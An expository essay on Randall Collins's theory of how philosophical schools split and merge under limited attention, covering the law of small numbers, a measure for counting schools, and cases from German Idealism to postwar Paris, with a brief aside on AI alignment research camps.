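# How Intellectual Schools Split and Merge When Attention Is Limited

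## Schools of thought and the limited attention they compete for

A school of thought is a group that defends a recognisable position and recruits successors to it. Philosophical schools include the Stoics, the Thomists and the logical positivists. Few schools stayed as their founders left them. Some split into rival schools, some merged with former opponents, and others ran out of pupils. Most histories of philosophy report these changes in order without offering a theory of them. The American sociologist Randall Collins offered one in *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), which covers ancient Greece, China, India, Japan, the Islamic world, medieval Christendom and modern Europe. Collins argued that a field of debate can support only a small number of schools at once, and that much of the splitting and merging comes from schools adjusting to that limit.

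Athens in the third century BC, for example, had four schools: Plato's Academy, Aristotle's Lyceum, the Stoa, and the Garden of Epicurus. Each taught a recognizably different doctrine and had its own succession of heads. Plato led the Academy for forty years and named his nephew Speusippus as his successor. Members elected later heads, and the succession continued until about 84 BC.

Anyone who joined the argument in Athens had to know roughly what these four schools held and say where they went wrong. The shared focus of a community of debate is its *attention space*. It has room for only a few positions that can win wide notice, and each of these is a *place* (Collins says "slot"). A fifth teacher could always start teaching a new doctrine, but would have no place until the established schools replied. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books made this point in April 1999, writing that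 failure in philosophy means finding nobody who will try to refute you. The last term, *material base*, means the jobs, money and institutions that let intellectuals work. In Athens these were the schools themselves, and elsewhere they have been monasteries, royal courts, universities and the market for books.

In Collins's theory, economic and political conditions affect ideas indirectly. The sociologist Henrik Lundberg (2014), in *Philosophical Thought and Its Existential Basis*, describes the theory's three levels: economic and political conditions shape the organisations that support intellectual life, those organisations support networks of people who argue with one another, and the networks produce the ideas. If a king closes the monasteries, some thinkers lose the support they need to go on arguing and the rest realign, but the closure itself neither refutes the monasteries' doctrine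 nor supplies a new one. Collins's theory therefore differs from older readings of a philosophy as the expression of a class or an age. Collins (2002), in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, says that intellectuals prize what is new and distinctive within their own argument, and that beliefs already common in the wider society count for little there.

People compete for attention because it gives them what Collins calls emotional energy, by which he means confidence, enthusiasm and the readiness to start things. Those who get attention from their peers work harder as a result, which tends to bring them more of it. People who get none lose heart, and many stop competing.

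### The law of small numbers

In a creative field of argument, according to Collins, about three to six schools manage to reproduce themselves for more than one or two generations. Collins named this the law of small numbers. (It has nothing to do with the statistical fallacy of the same name, the habit of trusting small samples too much.)

The lower limit follows from the nature of argument. A live debate needs at least two positions, and usually has at least three, because thinkers make their names by denying something that others hold. Collins finds that great philosophers turn up at least in pairs of contemporaries, and that a field with one dominant position is stagnant, under an orthodoxy left over from earlier work. Two schools seldom remain two for long, because once they have fixed the terms of a dispute, a newcomer can win notice by rejecting both of them or an assumption they share.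 Arcesilaus did this in Athens after becoming head of the Academy in about 265 BC. The Stoics had a theory of how people come to certain knowledge. Instead of proposing a rival theory, Arcesilaus argued that nobody had such knowledge, a kind of scepticism that depends on having dogmatists to attack.

The upper limit is harder to explain. In Lundberg's account of the theory, a school needs allies and recruits for its ideas to outlive its founders. Up to about six schools can each attract followers while remaining distinct and fairly united. Above that number, some schools fail to find disciples, and the total falls again. The New York Review of Books critic, who agrees with both limits, gives a reason closer to ordinary experience. Thinkers working out their own position have time to know perhaps two or three others well enough to argue against them. Bertrand Russell, for example, argued against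 the idealists, then Henri Bergson and the pragmatists, but showed no sign of knowing about Edmund Husserl.

Neither argument produces the number six. The reviewer's reasoning, taken literally, gives a maximum of three or four. Three schools make three pairs of opponents and six make fifteen, so keeping up with everybody quickly gets harder, but the arithmetic doesn't show when it becomes too much. Collins presents the figure as a regularity in the historical record, and the wording has changed slightly. The book gives a range of three to six, while the 2002 article gives three or more, but "rarely as many, it would appear, as six". The difference matters to anyone who counts five or six contenders in a field and wants to know whether it is full.

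The reviewer also suspects that the six at the top of the range may owe something to the people who drew up the traditional lists of Indian and Chinese philosophy, each of which has six classical schools. In the West, the reviewer usually finds no more than three schools in any one national or linguistic community, such as Thomism, Scotism and nominalism in the late Middle Ages, or idealism, realism and positivism in Britain between the wars.

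The qualification about national communities raises a difficulty, because the number of schools depends on where one attention space ends and another begins. French philosophers gave much of their attention to phenomenology from the 1930s, while British philosophers hardly noticed it. Logical positivism, at its height in the English-speaking world, had two adherents in France by the reviewer's count. The number of schools stays near three if the two countries are treated as separate attention spaces, but rises if they are treated as one. Collins says that every field, discipline and specialty is its own attention space. This is reasonable, but it makes his law hard to refute, since a field that seems to have nine schools may turn out to be three fields with three schools each. A fair test would set the boundaries before counting the schools, using evidence such as who responds to whom.

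The law has two further limits. The first is that it applies only to lineages that last longer than about thirty years. Over a few years a field can hold many more contenders, as the personal computer market did in the 1980s, and Collins has conceded that the theory still needs to explain how long it takes for their number to fall. The second concerns the natural sciences. According to Collins, scientists since about 1600 have tended to agree quickly on past results and move on, because defending an old position is less rewarding than being early to a new discovery. Rivalry continues at the research front, where questions are still open. In 2002 Collins sets scientific consensus aside and maintains the law for philosophy, the social sciences and the humanities.

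### How Collins counts

The evidence for the law is a very large set of charts in which Collins linked the philosophers of each tradition as teachers and pupils, acquaintances, or opponents. Time runs down each chart in generations of about 33 years. A school's line of teachers and pupils continues down the chart until the school fails to recruit new members.

Collins decided which philosophers to include on his charts, and how prominently, by how much space the standard histories of philosophy give them. He defends this measure as a rough index of how far a thinker's ideas reached later generations, which is how he defines greatness. The New York Review of Books reports that the method yields 136 major philosophers, 366 secondary ones and 2,152 minor ones across all the traditions. Lundberg puts the total slightly higher, at 2,670. Collins estimates that some 23 billion people lived during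 the period the charts cover, from 600 BC to AD 1900. Nineteen of the major figures come from modern Europe between 1600 and 1900, a span of nine generations.

In Collins's Greek charts, which cover 36 generations from 600 BC to AD 600, higher-ranked philosophers had more links on average to other philosophers on the chart. Collins added a top rank of "dominant" philosophers for this purpose, and Lundberg reproduces the averages for each rank. The eight dominant philosophers averaged 3.8 links to predecessors and contemporaries, compared with 2.0 for the 20 major figures, 1.3 for the 68 secondary ones and 0.7 for the 237 minor ones. Links to disciples fell more steeply, from an average of 4.0 for dominant philosophers to 2.2 for major, 1.0 for secondary and 0.4 for minor ones.

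Eminent philosophers also tended to know one another. Of the 28 dominant and major philosophers, 18 (64 percent) had a link to someone else in those two ranks, compared with 33 of the 68 secondary philosophers (49 percent).

The gradient is striking, but its meaning is uncertain. According to the theory, young thinkers first meet important people, pick up energy and a sense of which questions are live, and then do important work. As Lundberg notes, contacts made after a thinker is already famous do not support that claim, and lifetime averages cannot separate early contacts from late ones. Later writers also took more trouble to record the teachers and pupils of famous philosophers than those of obscure ones, which alone would produce some of the gradient.

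Critics have also disputed the rankings. The New York Review of Books critic finds most of them sensible but objects to placing Herbert Spencer among the stars and Vico and Bolzano in the second rank. Vico and Bolzano both worked far from the main centres, so their lower rank suits Collins's view that eminence depends on networks, although it comes from page counts rather than his own judgement. Collins also maintains that every generation in every tradition has two stars. The reviewer says that to sustain this claim for Greece, Collins has to promote Anaximander, of whose writing one sentence survives. The social theorist Steve Fuller, in *Fuller on Collins*, objects to the whole procedure. He argues that histories of philosophy record what the profession already thinks of itself, so counting their pages reproduces its prejudices, making Western philosophy appear the most progressive tradition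 and analytic philosophy the most successful current Western school.

The law of small numbers depends less on how individual thinkers are ranked than on how lineages are counted, and that count can't be read from the charts alone. Aristotle studied under Plato at the Academy for some twenty years and then founded the Lyceum. Most people would count two lineages, because the doctrines differ and the Lyceum had its own heads. But many pupils departed from their teachers by smaller steps, and somebody has to decide which steps were large enough to found a school. Because the upper limit is only six, a few such decisions could put a tradition inside or outside it.

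Lundberg also objects that the book contains no close study of philosophers meeting, corresponding or quarrelling at a conference, although Collins has argued elsewhere that a sociological claim becomes fully empirical only when the sociologist can show it at work in actual encounters between people. Collins says the historical record is too thin for this, but says in a later chapter that it is abundant from the eighteenth century onwards. Collins therefore infers the pull of emotional energy from the pattern of schools. Other theories predict rivalry among philosophers just as well, so the rivalry alone doesn't show that Collins has found its cause. The charts are fair evidence that lasting schools are few, but weaker evidence for Collins's explanation of why.

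### The rule of change

The law describes how many schools last, and Collins has a companion rule for how they change: "Strong positions subdivide, weak positions combine" (p. 116). Strength here mainly means material support. When a new base of support appears, such as a university system with posts to fill, the school that captures it has more places open to its members than one doctrine can occupy. Pupils who only repeat the master get no notice, so ambitious pupils take positions against each other and the school divides. When a base decays, the schools that relied on it all lose recruits, and old rivals find reasons to join forces. Weakness differs from crowding, since a school can lose its support even when the field has room for more schools.

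The rule can be tested. A well-funded school that stayed united for generations while places were open would count against it, as would a set of failing schools that kept quarrelling until the last one closed. An obvious alternative explanation is that schools divide because their members come to believe different things. The New York Review of Books critic thinks Collins leaves this out almost entirely, and says Russell and G. E. Moore attacked idealism because they thought it was false, not because attacking it was a good way to get noticed. Collins could reply that many people hold unpopular convictions but only some of them end up leading a school. The two explanations can both be true, in which case the question for any particular split is how much of it the competition for places explains.

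The same question applies to AI alignment, a much newer field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them. Theoretical alignment, or agent foundations, is mathematical and conceptual work on what agents and goals are, which its proponents want done before anyone builds advanced AI. Prosaic alignment is work on aligning AI that developers build by scaling up known machine-learning methods. Interpretability is work on understanding what happens inside trained neural networks. Each of these has a camp, a group that shares a research approach but may be looser than a school. Whether these camps are also schools in Collins's sense is an open question, and the field is younger than one of Collins's generations.

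## When a field counts as crowded or sparse

Collins's rule of change combines two separate claims, one about room in the field and the other about support, meaning whether a school's material base is growing or shrinking. A *crowded field* has more contending schools than places, so some will go unnoticed however good their arguments are. A *sparse field* has fewer schools than places, and a newcomer with a distinct position can expect a reply.

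In his 2002 article, Collins conflates the size of a school's base with the number of places in the attention space. He writes that a school that captures a growing base soon splits because "it has more slots in the attention space to fill". But new jobs don't create new places, so a field with at most six places still has at most six after the number of professors doubles. Growth can change who holds the places, as in Collins's Indian example. The Buddhists lost their monastic universities, the centres of debate moved to the new Hindu orders, and the Hindus then split repeatedly, taking over places that the Buddhists could no longer fill.

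This assumes that the number of places stays the same as a field grows. In *Three questions for a big book*, Lamont (2001) criticises Collins for neglecting how a field's size affects the law of small numbers. If larger fields have more places, then growth relieves crowding as well as supporting new schools, and the two claims become harder to distinguish. Researchers have since looked for the effect of size in very large scientific fields.

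With the two claims kept separate, there are four possible situations.

| | Material base growing | Material base shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Few schools for the places (sparse field) | Schools split. Places are open, and there are posts for the people who take them. | The claims conflict. Open places favour splitting, while lost posts favour merging. |
| Many schools for the places (crowded field) | The claims conflict. New posts favour splitting, while the lack of places discourages it. | Schools merge or die out. They lack both notice and support. |

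Ambitious students can get both a job and attention by disagreeing with their teachers when a field is sparse and its base is growing. When the field is crowded and its base is shrinking, they can get neither, and old rivals benefit from pooling their remaining students and posts.

The other two cells are harder. Suppose universities are hiring in a subject that already has eight schools. The founder of a ninth can get a salary, students and perhaps a journal, so nothing forces the group to close or join another. But members of the other eight have no time to respond to its work. *Collins on Academic Stagnation* (2009), a blog post, quotes Collins on a similar condition. He writes that creativity needs a balance among factions that share a focus of attention, and that without this focus a field may settle into routine while keeping its institutions and its many intellectuals. Such a field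 will probably accumulate groups that few outsiders can name. Whether to call this splitting depends on whether a group has to be noticed to count as a school.

Suppose a field has only two schools, both teaching in the colleges of a religious order, and the order starts closing the colleges. A rebel could attract listeners, but there would be no posts for the rebel's pupils. Merging would save money, but it would remove the opponents each school argues against and leave the field with a single position, which Collins associates with stagnation. His claim about support therefore predicts a merger, while his lower limit works against it. If the closures come quickly, the schools will probably merge for lack of posts before anyone founds a new school in the open places.

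Collins uses the term "intellectual fortresses" for schools whose base is neither growing nor shrinking. The four schools of Athens owned property, had steady funding, and kept up much the same disputes for several centuries. In the late Middle Ages, the Thomists, Scotists and nominalists each controlled their own universities and kept opponents out of the curriculum and the professorial chairs. These schools criticised one another sharply but kept their basic positions. Wealth alone, then, does not make a school divide, and "strong" in Collins's rule has to mean something closer to "growing". If Athens had room for six schools, two places stayed open for centuries, which would mean that open places have little effect without growth. The other possibility is that Athens had room for only about four.

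### Counting schools by their share of attention

Testing any of this requires a way to count schools. A simple headcount gives the same weight to a school that everyone argues with and a school that consists of three friends and a newsletter. Economists face a similar problem with firms, and they measure the concentration of a market by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. Political scientists use the inverse of that sum to count parties. The same formula gives an *effective number of schools*:

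N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²)

Here k is the number of schools, and each s is one school's share of the field's attention, with the shares adding up to 1. If attention is measured by citations, the sum in the brackets is the chance that two citations picked at random refer to the same school. N equals k when all the schools have equal shares, and falls further below k as the shares become more unequal.

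If four schools hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the attention, the squares of their shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. These add up to 0.30, so N is 1/0.30, or 3.3. In a field with three schools at 30 percent each and ten more at 1 percent each, the three large schools contribute 0.27 to the sum and the ten small ones 0.001, so N is 1/0.271, or 3.7. The second field has thirteen schools and the first has four, but attention is divided about as widely in both.

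The gap between N and the number of schools shows how crowded a field is. N alone is not enough, because it measures how people divide their attention and not how many schools compete for it. If Collins is right, N will rarely stay above six however many schools compete. In the field of thirteen, ten schools share a tenth of the attention, as much as the smallest school in the other field gets alone.

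Fields with similar values of N can also differ in structure. A field where one school has half the attention and ten others have 5 percent each has an N of 3.6, close to the 3.7 for the field of thirteen, but it has one dominant school and no strong rival. Anyone reporting N should therefore report the largest share as well.

The measure helps in deciding which groups are separate schools. *The Law of Small Numbers* (2007), a short blog post, suggests that people who cannot keep track of every position treat the smaller sects as variations on the larger ones. If a historian assigns the ten small schools in the field of thirteen to the three large ones in this way, the headcount drops from thirteen to three, but N only drops from 3.7 to 3.0. Mistakes about large schools matter more, since treating two of the three as one and leaving the small schools separate lowers N to 2.2.

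Participants may disagree about whether two large groups are one school. Collins recalls that in American sociology in the 1970s, the ethnomethodologists fought most bitterly with the symbolic interactionists, the group nearest to them. The ethnomethodologists followed Harold Garfinkel in studying how people construct their sense of everyday reality. The symbolic interactionists complained that the newcomers' claims were absurdly extreme, which would make the two groups separate schools, but also that they themselves had made the same claims first, which would make both groups one school.

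### How long a school has to last

The count also depends on the period it covers. According to Collins, Martin Heidegger and Nicolai Hartmann both held junior posts at Marburg in the early 1920s and were seen as rising young men. Max Scheler was also briefly famous. A count of the attention paid to Edmund Husserl's followers in those years would have given all three a substantial share, but in the longer run Heidegger won most of the fame.

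Two ways of counting schools over thirty years can give different results. Suppose three schools share all the attention equally for fifteen years, and three different schools then replace them and do the same for the next fifteen. N is 3 in each half. Adding up the attention over the whole period gives an N of 6, while counting only the schools that still have pupils at the end gives 3. Collins's law concerns lasting lineages, so the count of survivors is the relevant one. Someone looking for an audience is affected by how attention is divided at the time.

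Collins suspects that other kinds of rivalry have other limits. He thinks some version of the law holds in art, music and literature, perhaps with a different maximum. In politics, he sees a tendency towards two sides during crises but leaves open what happens in calmer periods. For markets, he cites the sociologist Harrison White's argument that a firm needs at least one major rival to define the business they are both in. Collins takes White to imply an upper limit as well, with market shares falling sharply after about six or eight firms. He also cites Stefan Klusemann's research on collapsing states, in which many revolutionary and paramilitary movements gave way within ten to fifteen years to one dominant movement, such as the Bolsheviks or the Nazis.

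These limits suggest that the number of places depends on what a field requires of people. Voters in a crisis have to pick a side, while philosophers can disagree with several opponents at once. If an intellectual dispute turns into a fight over who controls a department, it might therefore shrink to two sides for a while, even though the participants still hold five different views. Anyone who counted schools during the fight would undercount them.

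The thirty-year requirement seriously limits how Collins's law applies to young fields. A field that began fifteen years ago could have ten active schools without breaking the law, and having only four would not confirm it. AI alignment is one such field. N can measure how researchers now divide their attention among the alignment camps, but only later observers can count the lasting lineages.

### Where one attention space ends

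N depends even more on where the field's boundary lies. Suppose that philosophers in each of two countries divide their attention equally among three local schools and ignore the other country. Each country has an N of 3. If a historian treats them as one field and gives the countries equal weight, N is 6. If one country instead has 80 percent of the combined attention, N is 4.4. The schools and the philosophers' reading habits are the same in all three calculations.

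Boundaries in time cause the same difficulty. The New York Review of Books notes that Collins divides European philosophy into three communities, ancient, medieval and modern, but treats China as one. Yet China had a gap from about 100 BC to AD 300, which the reviewer considers as large as the European gap between Boethius (died 525) and Erigena (died about 877). Collins also places the boundary between medieval and modern Europe between Francisco Suárez, the last great scholastic, and Francis Bacon, although there was hardly any gap between them.

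Disciplines also differ in how much of the field their members follow. The reviewer observes that philosophers all take an interest in one another's work, while serious historians mostly guard their own small area of the past. Six schools may therefore be a sensible maximum for philosophy in a whole country, but in history the same limit might apply to the study of a single reign.

Patterns of reply are the best guide to a field's boundary, but they do not always follow obvious lines. By the 1930s the existentialist phenomenologists and the logical positivists had little in common, but each used the other as an example of how not to do philosophy. Collins points out that Rudolf Carnap and Heidegger, prominent on opposite sides, had both studied under Heinrich Rickert. Their dispute belongs in one attention space, while French phenomenologists and British philosophers of the same decades belong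 in separate ones because they hardly read each other. A workable rule would be to treat two groups as one field when each directs a substantial part of its replies to the other.

Even a boundary drawn this way will move. Collins remarks that dividing a field into specialties reduces conflict and opens up careers, because each specialty has its own competition for attention. One crowded field can become several sparse ones. Someone who counts each specialty separately after the split will see no crowding, even though crowding may have caused the split. Outsiders can also undo a boundary. After the structure of DNA made James Watson famous, he tried to remake Harvard's biology department around molecular biology and declared field biologists out of date. According to Collins, the field biologists responded by founding ecology as a new subdiscipline. A historian testing the law should therefore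 draw the boundary at the start of the period and keep it there, even if the participants later separate.

### The charge of circularity

The most damaging objection to the law is that it may be circular. Nobody can observe a place directly. If a historian concludes that a field had four places because four schools survived, the historian can't then explain that the others disappeared because there were too few places.

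Arthur Schopenhauer lectured at the University of Berlin in 1820, when Hegel was becoming the dominant philosopher there, and attracted almost no attention. Collins explains that varieties of Idealism had taken all the slots, so people saw Schopenhauer's philosophy of the will as another variant of Fichte's. In Collins's account, a reaction against Hegel in the 1850s and 1860s opened new slots, and Schopenhauer got one. This may well be true, but Collins doesn't count the slots in Berlin in 1820 or in 1860, and the main evidence that they were full and later open is that Schopenhauer first failed and then succeeded.

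The best reply to the charge of circularity is that Collins also makes a prediction. He says that when more than six schools thrive in one generation, several of them fail to recruit followers in the next. A historian can first count the contenders using evidence from the time, such as enrolments, journals and published replies, and then check which of them recruited followers in the next generation. The argument is then no longer circular, because the count doesn't depend on the outcome. The 2007 post also calls the law testable.

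A test of this kind needs a comparison, because schools die for many reasons. If every school in any field had an even chance of lasting another generation, a field with ten schools would have about five left, which is within Collins's range, even with no limit on attention. A field with four would have about two. The evidence supports Collins only if schools in crowded fields are less likely to survive than schools with similar material support in sparse fields. If half the schools survive in both kinds of field, the small numbers can be explained without a special law.

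The claim about support can become circular in the same way. A historian who calls a school strong because it divided, or weak because it merged, has assumed the rule of change instead of testing it. Testing it requires records of posts, income and student numbers made before the split or merger. These are often easier to find than evidence of attention, because universities and monasteries kept accounts.

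### Missing losers

Counting the contenders first works only if the record includes the ones that failed. The historians of philosophy Collins relied on write mostly about thinkers whom later generations kept reading. Fuller (2000), in *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy*, lists other ways to decide what counts as philosophy, such as surveying the public, tracing the references in philosophical works, or going by the schools philosophers said they belonged to. By Fuller's account, Collins mainly used the official version in professional histories.

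Fuller's examples show how later categories can remove people from the count. William Whewell, Pierre Duhem and Ernst Mach helped found the philosophy of science, but they also took part in the major scientific disputes of their day, usually on the losing side. Fuller suggests that later readers may have imposed the hard line between science and philosophy on them. If so, histories could omit a school that argued about both because historians of each subject left it to historians of the other. In the twentieth century, academic philosophers accused Karl Popper, Friedrich Hayek, Thomas Kuhn and Noam Chomsky of doing something less than philosophy, so historians who adopt that judgement would leave out some of the best-known participants in the debates.

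Gilbert (2016), in *Elias and the Sociology of Ideas*, makes a similar objection about Søren Kierkegaard. Collins connects Kierkegaard to the wider network through Friedrich Schelling, whose lectures he attended. But Kierkegaard wrote that the lectures disappointed him, and there is no evidence that he tried to speak with Schelling privately. Parts of his first major work, *Either/Or*, began as notes from his early twenties and drafts for Copenhagen newspapers and journals. The local debate included Johan Ludvig Heiberg, who promoted Hegel in popular literary journals, and Bishop Mynster, who denied that Hegel's ideas could settle theological disputes. Gilbert argues that Collins misses this circle because he counts only canonical philosophers as powerful contacts. As a result, Kierkegaard looks isolated in Collins's charts, despite the many-sided debate in Copenhagen.

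Collins has some good answers. His sources include detailed works such as the Cambridge histories, which, according to The New York Review of Books, cover many more people than a one-volume survey would. His charts include minor philosophers such as Anchipylus and Moschus, of the school of Elis, whom very few specialists could identify. He also acknowledges the gaps in an appendix called "The Incompleteness of Our Historical Picture". And page counts suit his aim of explaining which ideas lasted.

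These answers defend the charts as a record of influence, but they help less with the upper limit, because leaving out failed schools would make the law look better supported than it is. For example, one generation might have had five schools and another twelve, with four surviving from each. If historians forgot most of the failures, both generations would appear to have had about five schools, nearly all of them successful. Historians also have limited attention, and a book with a chapter for each school can't have very many chapters, so some of the regularity Collins found may come from how people write histories.

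Records made before anyone knew the outcome would reduce this problem. For recent fields, these include conference programmes, grant applications and citations from the period being studied. They are also biased, since groups without money leave fewer documents, but they don't depend on who won later.

Even a count free of these biases might not produce the same limit everywhere. Misztal and Freundlieb (2003), in *The Curious Historical Determinism of Randall Collins*, question the search for universal patterns of intellectual change and recommend more interpretation and less explanation. The charge of determinism fits Collins's account of Schopenhauer better than it fits his theory as a whole. As the New York Review critic notes, Collins does not claim to predict the content of new philosophies. His theory predicts that some schools in a crowded field will fail, but not which ones. The objection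 to universal patterns applies more strongly to his claim that the limit is about six schools in every civilisation. But a historian could estimate the limit separately for each field and still test whether schools fail more often above it.

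## How a successful school splits

Collins expects a school to divide into rivals soon after it wins, a process called *fission*. A new material base appears, such as a reformed university system. One movement establishes itself there early and takes most of the posts, while the older schools lose recruits and drop out of the debate. The winners usually have teachers in common, share most of their ideas and have spent years attacking the same opponents. Once those opponents have gone, this small group has the attention space to itself. Readers have little reason to follow five authors with one doctrine, so they follow the most famous and take the others for disciples. Anyone in the group who wants an independent reputation has to reject something the rest believe. The rest have to answer, and the old allies become one another's main opponents.

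Suppose a victorious movement has 60 percent of a field's attention and two older schools have 20 percent each. N, the effective number of schools, is then 2.3. If the movement divides into three equal schools, all five schools have 20 percent each, and N rises to 5. The movement's members have divided up room that its beaten rivals used to hold, while the number of places in the field has stayed the same. This is probably the most charitable reading of Collins's remark that a growing school has more slots to fill. If each of the three new schools split into three again, the field would have eleven schools, and most of them could expect little attention. The first round of splitting should therefore benefit the movement's members much more than the second.

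### The German Idealists

In the 1780s German universities had a poor reputation. Asterisk's *The Origin of the Research University* describes an influential 1783 novel in which a character remarks that nobody could adapt an institution from the time of the Crusades to the modern world. Some radicals wanted to abolish universities. Philosophy professors ranked below their colleagues in theology, law and medicine, and mostly taught students preparing to study those subjects.

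In Collins's account, the Idealists led the reform that produced the modern research university, where professors claimed posts on the strength of original work. Their philosophy suited this claim because it described a world made of ideas that unfold in freedom. Collins gives Johann Gottlieb Fichte much of the credit for organising the movement. The New York Review of Books reports that Fichte made Immanuel Kant a great philosopher in retrospect.

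Kant argued in 1781 that the mind supplies the basic forms of experience, including space and time, and that people cannot know things as they are in themselves. Many readers thought he was denying that the external world exists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *German Idealism*, he hoped that well-known philosophers such as Moses Mendelssohn would help him correct this misreading. Karl Leonhard Reinhold helped more effectively. He taught Kant's philosophy at the University of Jena from 1787 and soon began to revise it.

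Fichte succeeded Reinhold at Jena in 1794. He was already famous, because his first book had appeared anonymously two years earlier and readers had taken it for Kant's. Fichte said he was following the spirit of Kant's philosophy, if not the letter. He dropped the unknowable things in themselves and tried to derive all experience from the activity of the self. Kant publicly called the system indefensible in 1799. That year Fichte also lost his post after accusations of atheism and moved to Berlin.

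Friedrich Schelling, who became a professor at Jena in 1798 at 23, began as Fichte's most gifted ally. He came to think that Fichte had reduced nature to an obstacle for the self to overcome. Schelling gave nature a creative activity of its own, and by 1801 he was treating mind and nature as two sides of a single absolute. Fichte replied that this abandoned the philosophy's starting point. Their correspondence ended in 1802.

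G. W. F. Hegel roomed with Schelling when they were students at Tübingen. He was five years older but had published almost nothing when he joined Schelling at Jena in 1801. His first philosophical book defended Schelling's system against Fichte's, the two men edited a journal together, and readers took Hegel for Schelling's disciple. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel mocked the idea of an absolute in which every difference disappears, comparing it to a night in which all cows are black. He argued instead that the absolute develops through conflict and comes to know itself in the course of history. Schelling took the joke personally, and their friendship ended.

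The sequence fits Collins's account well in one respect. Each philosopher kept most of what his nearest predecessor had taught but denied one central part of it, which gave him a doctrine that readers could distinguish from the last. But neither Fichte nor Hegel began by announcing a break. Fichte presented his system as true Kantianism until Kant rejected it, and Hegel spent six years as Schelling's ally. A newcomer apparently does better to reach readers through his association with a famous philosopher before disagreeing with him.

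The dates cause more trouble. The University of Berlin, the model for the new system, opened in 1810 with Fichte as the first head of its philosophy faculty. By then Kant had disowned Fichte, Fichte had broken with Schelling, and Schelling had broken with Hegel, so Berlin's new posts can't have caused these splits. Collins dates the university revolution more loosely, to the turn of the century, so he could point to Jena instead. Jena was lively but unstable. Fichte left in 1799 and Schelling in 1803, and most of the remaining circle had scattered by the time Napoleon defeated the Prussians there in 1806.

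The Idealists also began to quarrel while they still had rivals and were only becoming dominant. Breazeale's *Fichte and Schilling* describes the German philosophy of the 1790s as a confusing scene of rival factions, many of them attached to particular universities or periodicals, in which the Kantians were one party among several.

The new university explains the later stages better. Hegel took Fichte's old chair at Berlin in 1818 and became the leading philosopher in Germany, overshadowing others such as Schopenhauer. Schelling later defended a conservative religious idealism against the school of Hegel, his former roommate. In 1841, ten years after Hegel's death, the Prussian government brought Schelling to Berlin to oppose Hegel's followers. His lectures there disappointed Kierkegaard.

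Other countries provide better evidence that the university mattered. *The German University System and the Universal Emergence of Idealist Philosophy* (2013), a blog post on Collins's chapter about the reform, lists the places that copied the German system: Scandinavia in the early 1800s, England in 1872, the United States in the 1870s and 1880s, and Italy, first in the north and then in the south. Idealism followed in each of them, and also in Japan, which adopted the system between the 1870s and the 1890s. Japanese professors revived Buddhist philosophy as the basis for their idealism because, Collins says, it could most easily become a religion of reason. Shinto was too particular to one nation, and Neo-Confucianism was already largely secular.

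Japan is a good case because its religious background was so different. But governments that imported the German university also imported German books and sent students to Germany, so some of the spread of Idealism may be plain copying. The comparison also covers only how Idealism arrived, not how it split. Testing whether schools split abroad would require counting the Idealist schools in each country before and after the universities expanded.

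### Paris after the war and India after the Buddhists

Jean-Paul Sartre, Albert Camus and Maurice Merleau-Ponty went from comrades to opponents in less than ten years. Collins describes their material base as a mixture peculiar to Paris, in which publishing, the theatre and the universities shared one audience. Sartre and Camus had reviewed each other's early books before they met in June 1943 at the opening of one of Sartre's plays. A year later Sartre asked Camus to direct and act in another, *No Exit*. After the liberation, they were France's most celebrated writers. Camus edited the newspaper *Combat*, and Sartre directed the journal *Les Temps modernes*.

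Aronson's *Camus/Sartre* describes how the two men's friendship ended. In 1952 Sartre's journal ran a hostile review of Camus's book *The Rebel*. Camus answered with a letter coldly addressed "To the Editor", and Sartre replied with a long personal attack. The issue with their exchange sold out, was reprinted, and sold out again, and at least a dozen newspaper and magazine articles discussed the quarrel. The two men never spoke again. Merleau-Ponty, an old schoolmate of Sartre's, also fell out with him over what Merleau-Ponty called Sartre's "ultra-Bolshevism".

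The splits among the Hindus after the Buddhists' decline took centuries. Two Hindu schools, Mimamsa and Vedanta, based their philosophy on the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures. According to RE:ONLINE's *Hindu Philosophies*, Mimamsa concentrated on the earlier parts and defended the performance of ritual, while Vedanta concentrated on the later parts, the Upanishads, and sought insight into ultimate reality. Vedanta then divided further. Shankara, in the eighth or ninth century, taught that the self and ultimate reality are one, and that separate selves and physical objects belong to a lower level of truth. Ramanuja and Madhva later rejected this and founded their own schools of Vedanta, each with its own reading of the same texts.

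Only some of this counts as fission after a victory. According to the encyclopedia article *Indian Philosophy*, Mimamsa and the other older Hindu systems began in earlier centuries and have lasted to the present, so their disagreements did not depend on the Buddhists' decline. The divisions within Vedanta fit the theory better. From about 1000, the same article says, many philosophical positions became attached to religious movements devoted to Shiva or Vishnu, which would have given a new school its own followers and support. Collins finds similar splits among the Neo-Confucians of Sung dynasty China, whose movement started with two brothers, their uncle and a neighbour.

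### Why the nearest neighbours fight hardest

A rival with nearly the same position is much more of a threat than a distant opponent. The two close rivals compete for the same students and the same place, and if readers decide that one of them has said everything, the other has nothing left to offer. Collins thinks distant opponents are often useful to each other. The existentialists and the logical positivists, for instance, lost no readers by attacking each other.

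Collins's example from his own discipline, sociology, is the 1970s quarrel between ethnomethodologists and symbolic interactionists. The ethnomethodologists attacked the whole profession by claiming that existing sociology rested on naive ideas about social order. Their bitterest conflict was with the symbolic interactionists, who also studied how people make sense of social life, even though the positivists, who wanted to model sociology on the natural sciences, would seem the more likely opponents. The symbolic interactionists called the ethnomethodologists' claims absurd, but also said that symbolic interactionism had already made them.

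The symbolic interactionists' claim to have had the idea first makes sense if they thought the topic belonged to them and saw newcomers getting the attention for it. It is harder to explain as a pure disagreement about ideas, because people don't normally demand credit for a view they think is false.

The bitterness alone would be weaker evidence, because people who cared only about the truth might also argue most with those closest to them. Neighbours share enough assumptions to find the exact point where they differ, while a positivist and an ethnomethodologist might not agree on what would settle an argument. Collins is also recalling what he "often heard" in a field where he worked, which is useful testimony but not a measurement. A fairer test would use the journals of the period to compare how often each group criticised its neighbours and its more distant opponents, and how often the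 criticism was about credit.

Karl Marx also preferred to attack people in his own circles. In the early 1840s he belonged to the Young Hegelians, a group of radicals who met in Berlin coffee houses. In *The German Ideology*, written in 1846, he savaged Ludwig Feuerbach, Bruno Bauer and Max Stirner, three fellow members who had published their own systems before he did. He later saved his harshest words for Mikhail Bakunin and Wilhelm Weitling, who were prominent in the revolutionary movement he hoped to lead.

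### Why pupils of famous teachers break away

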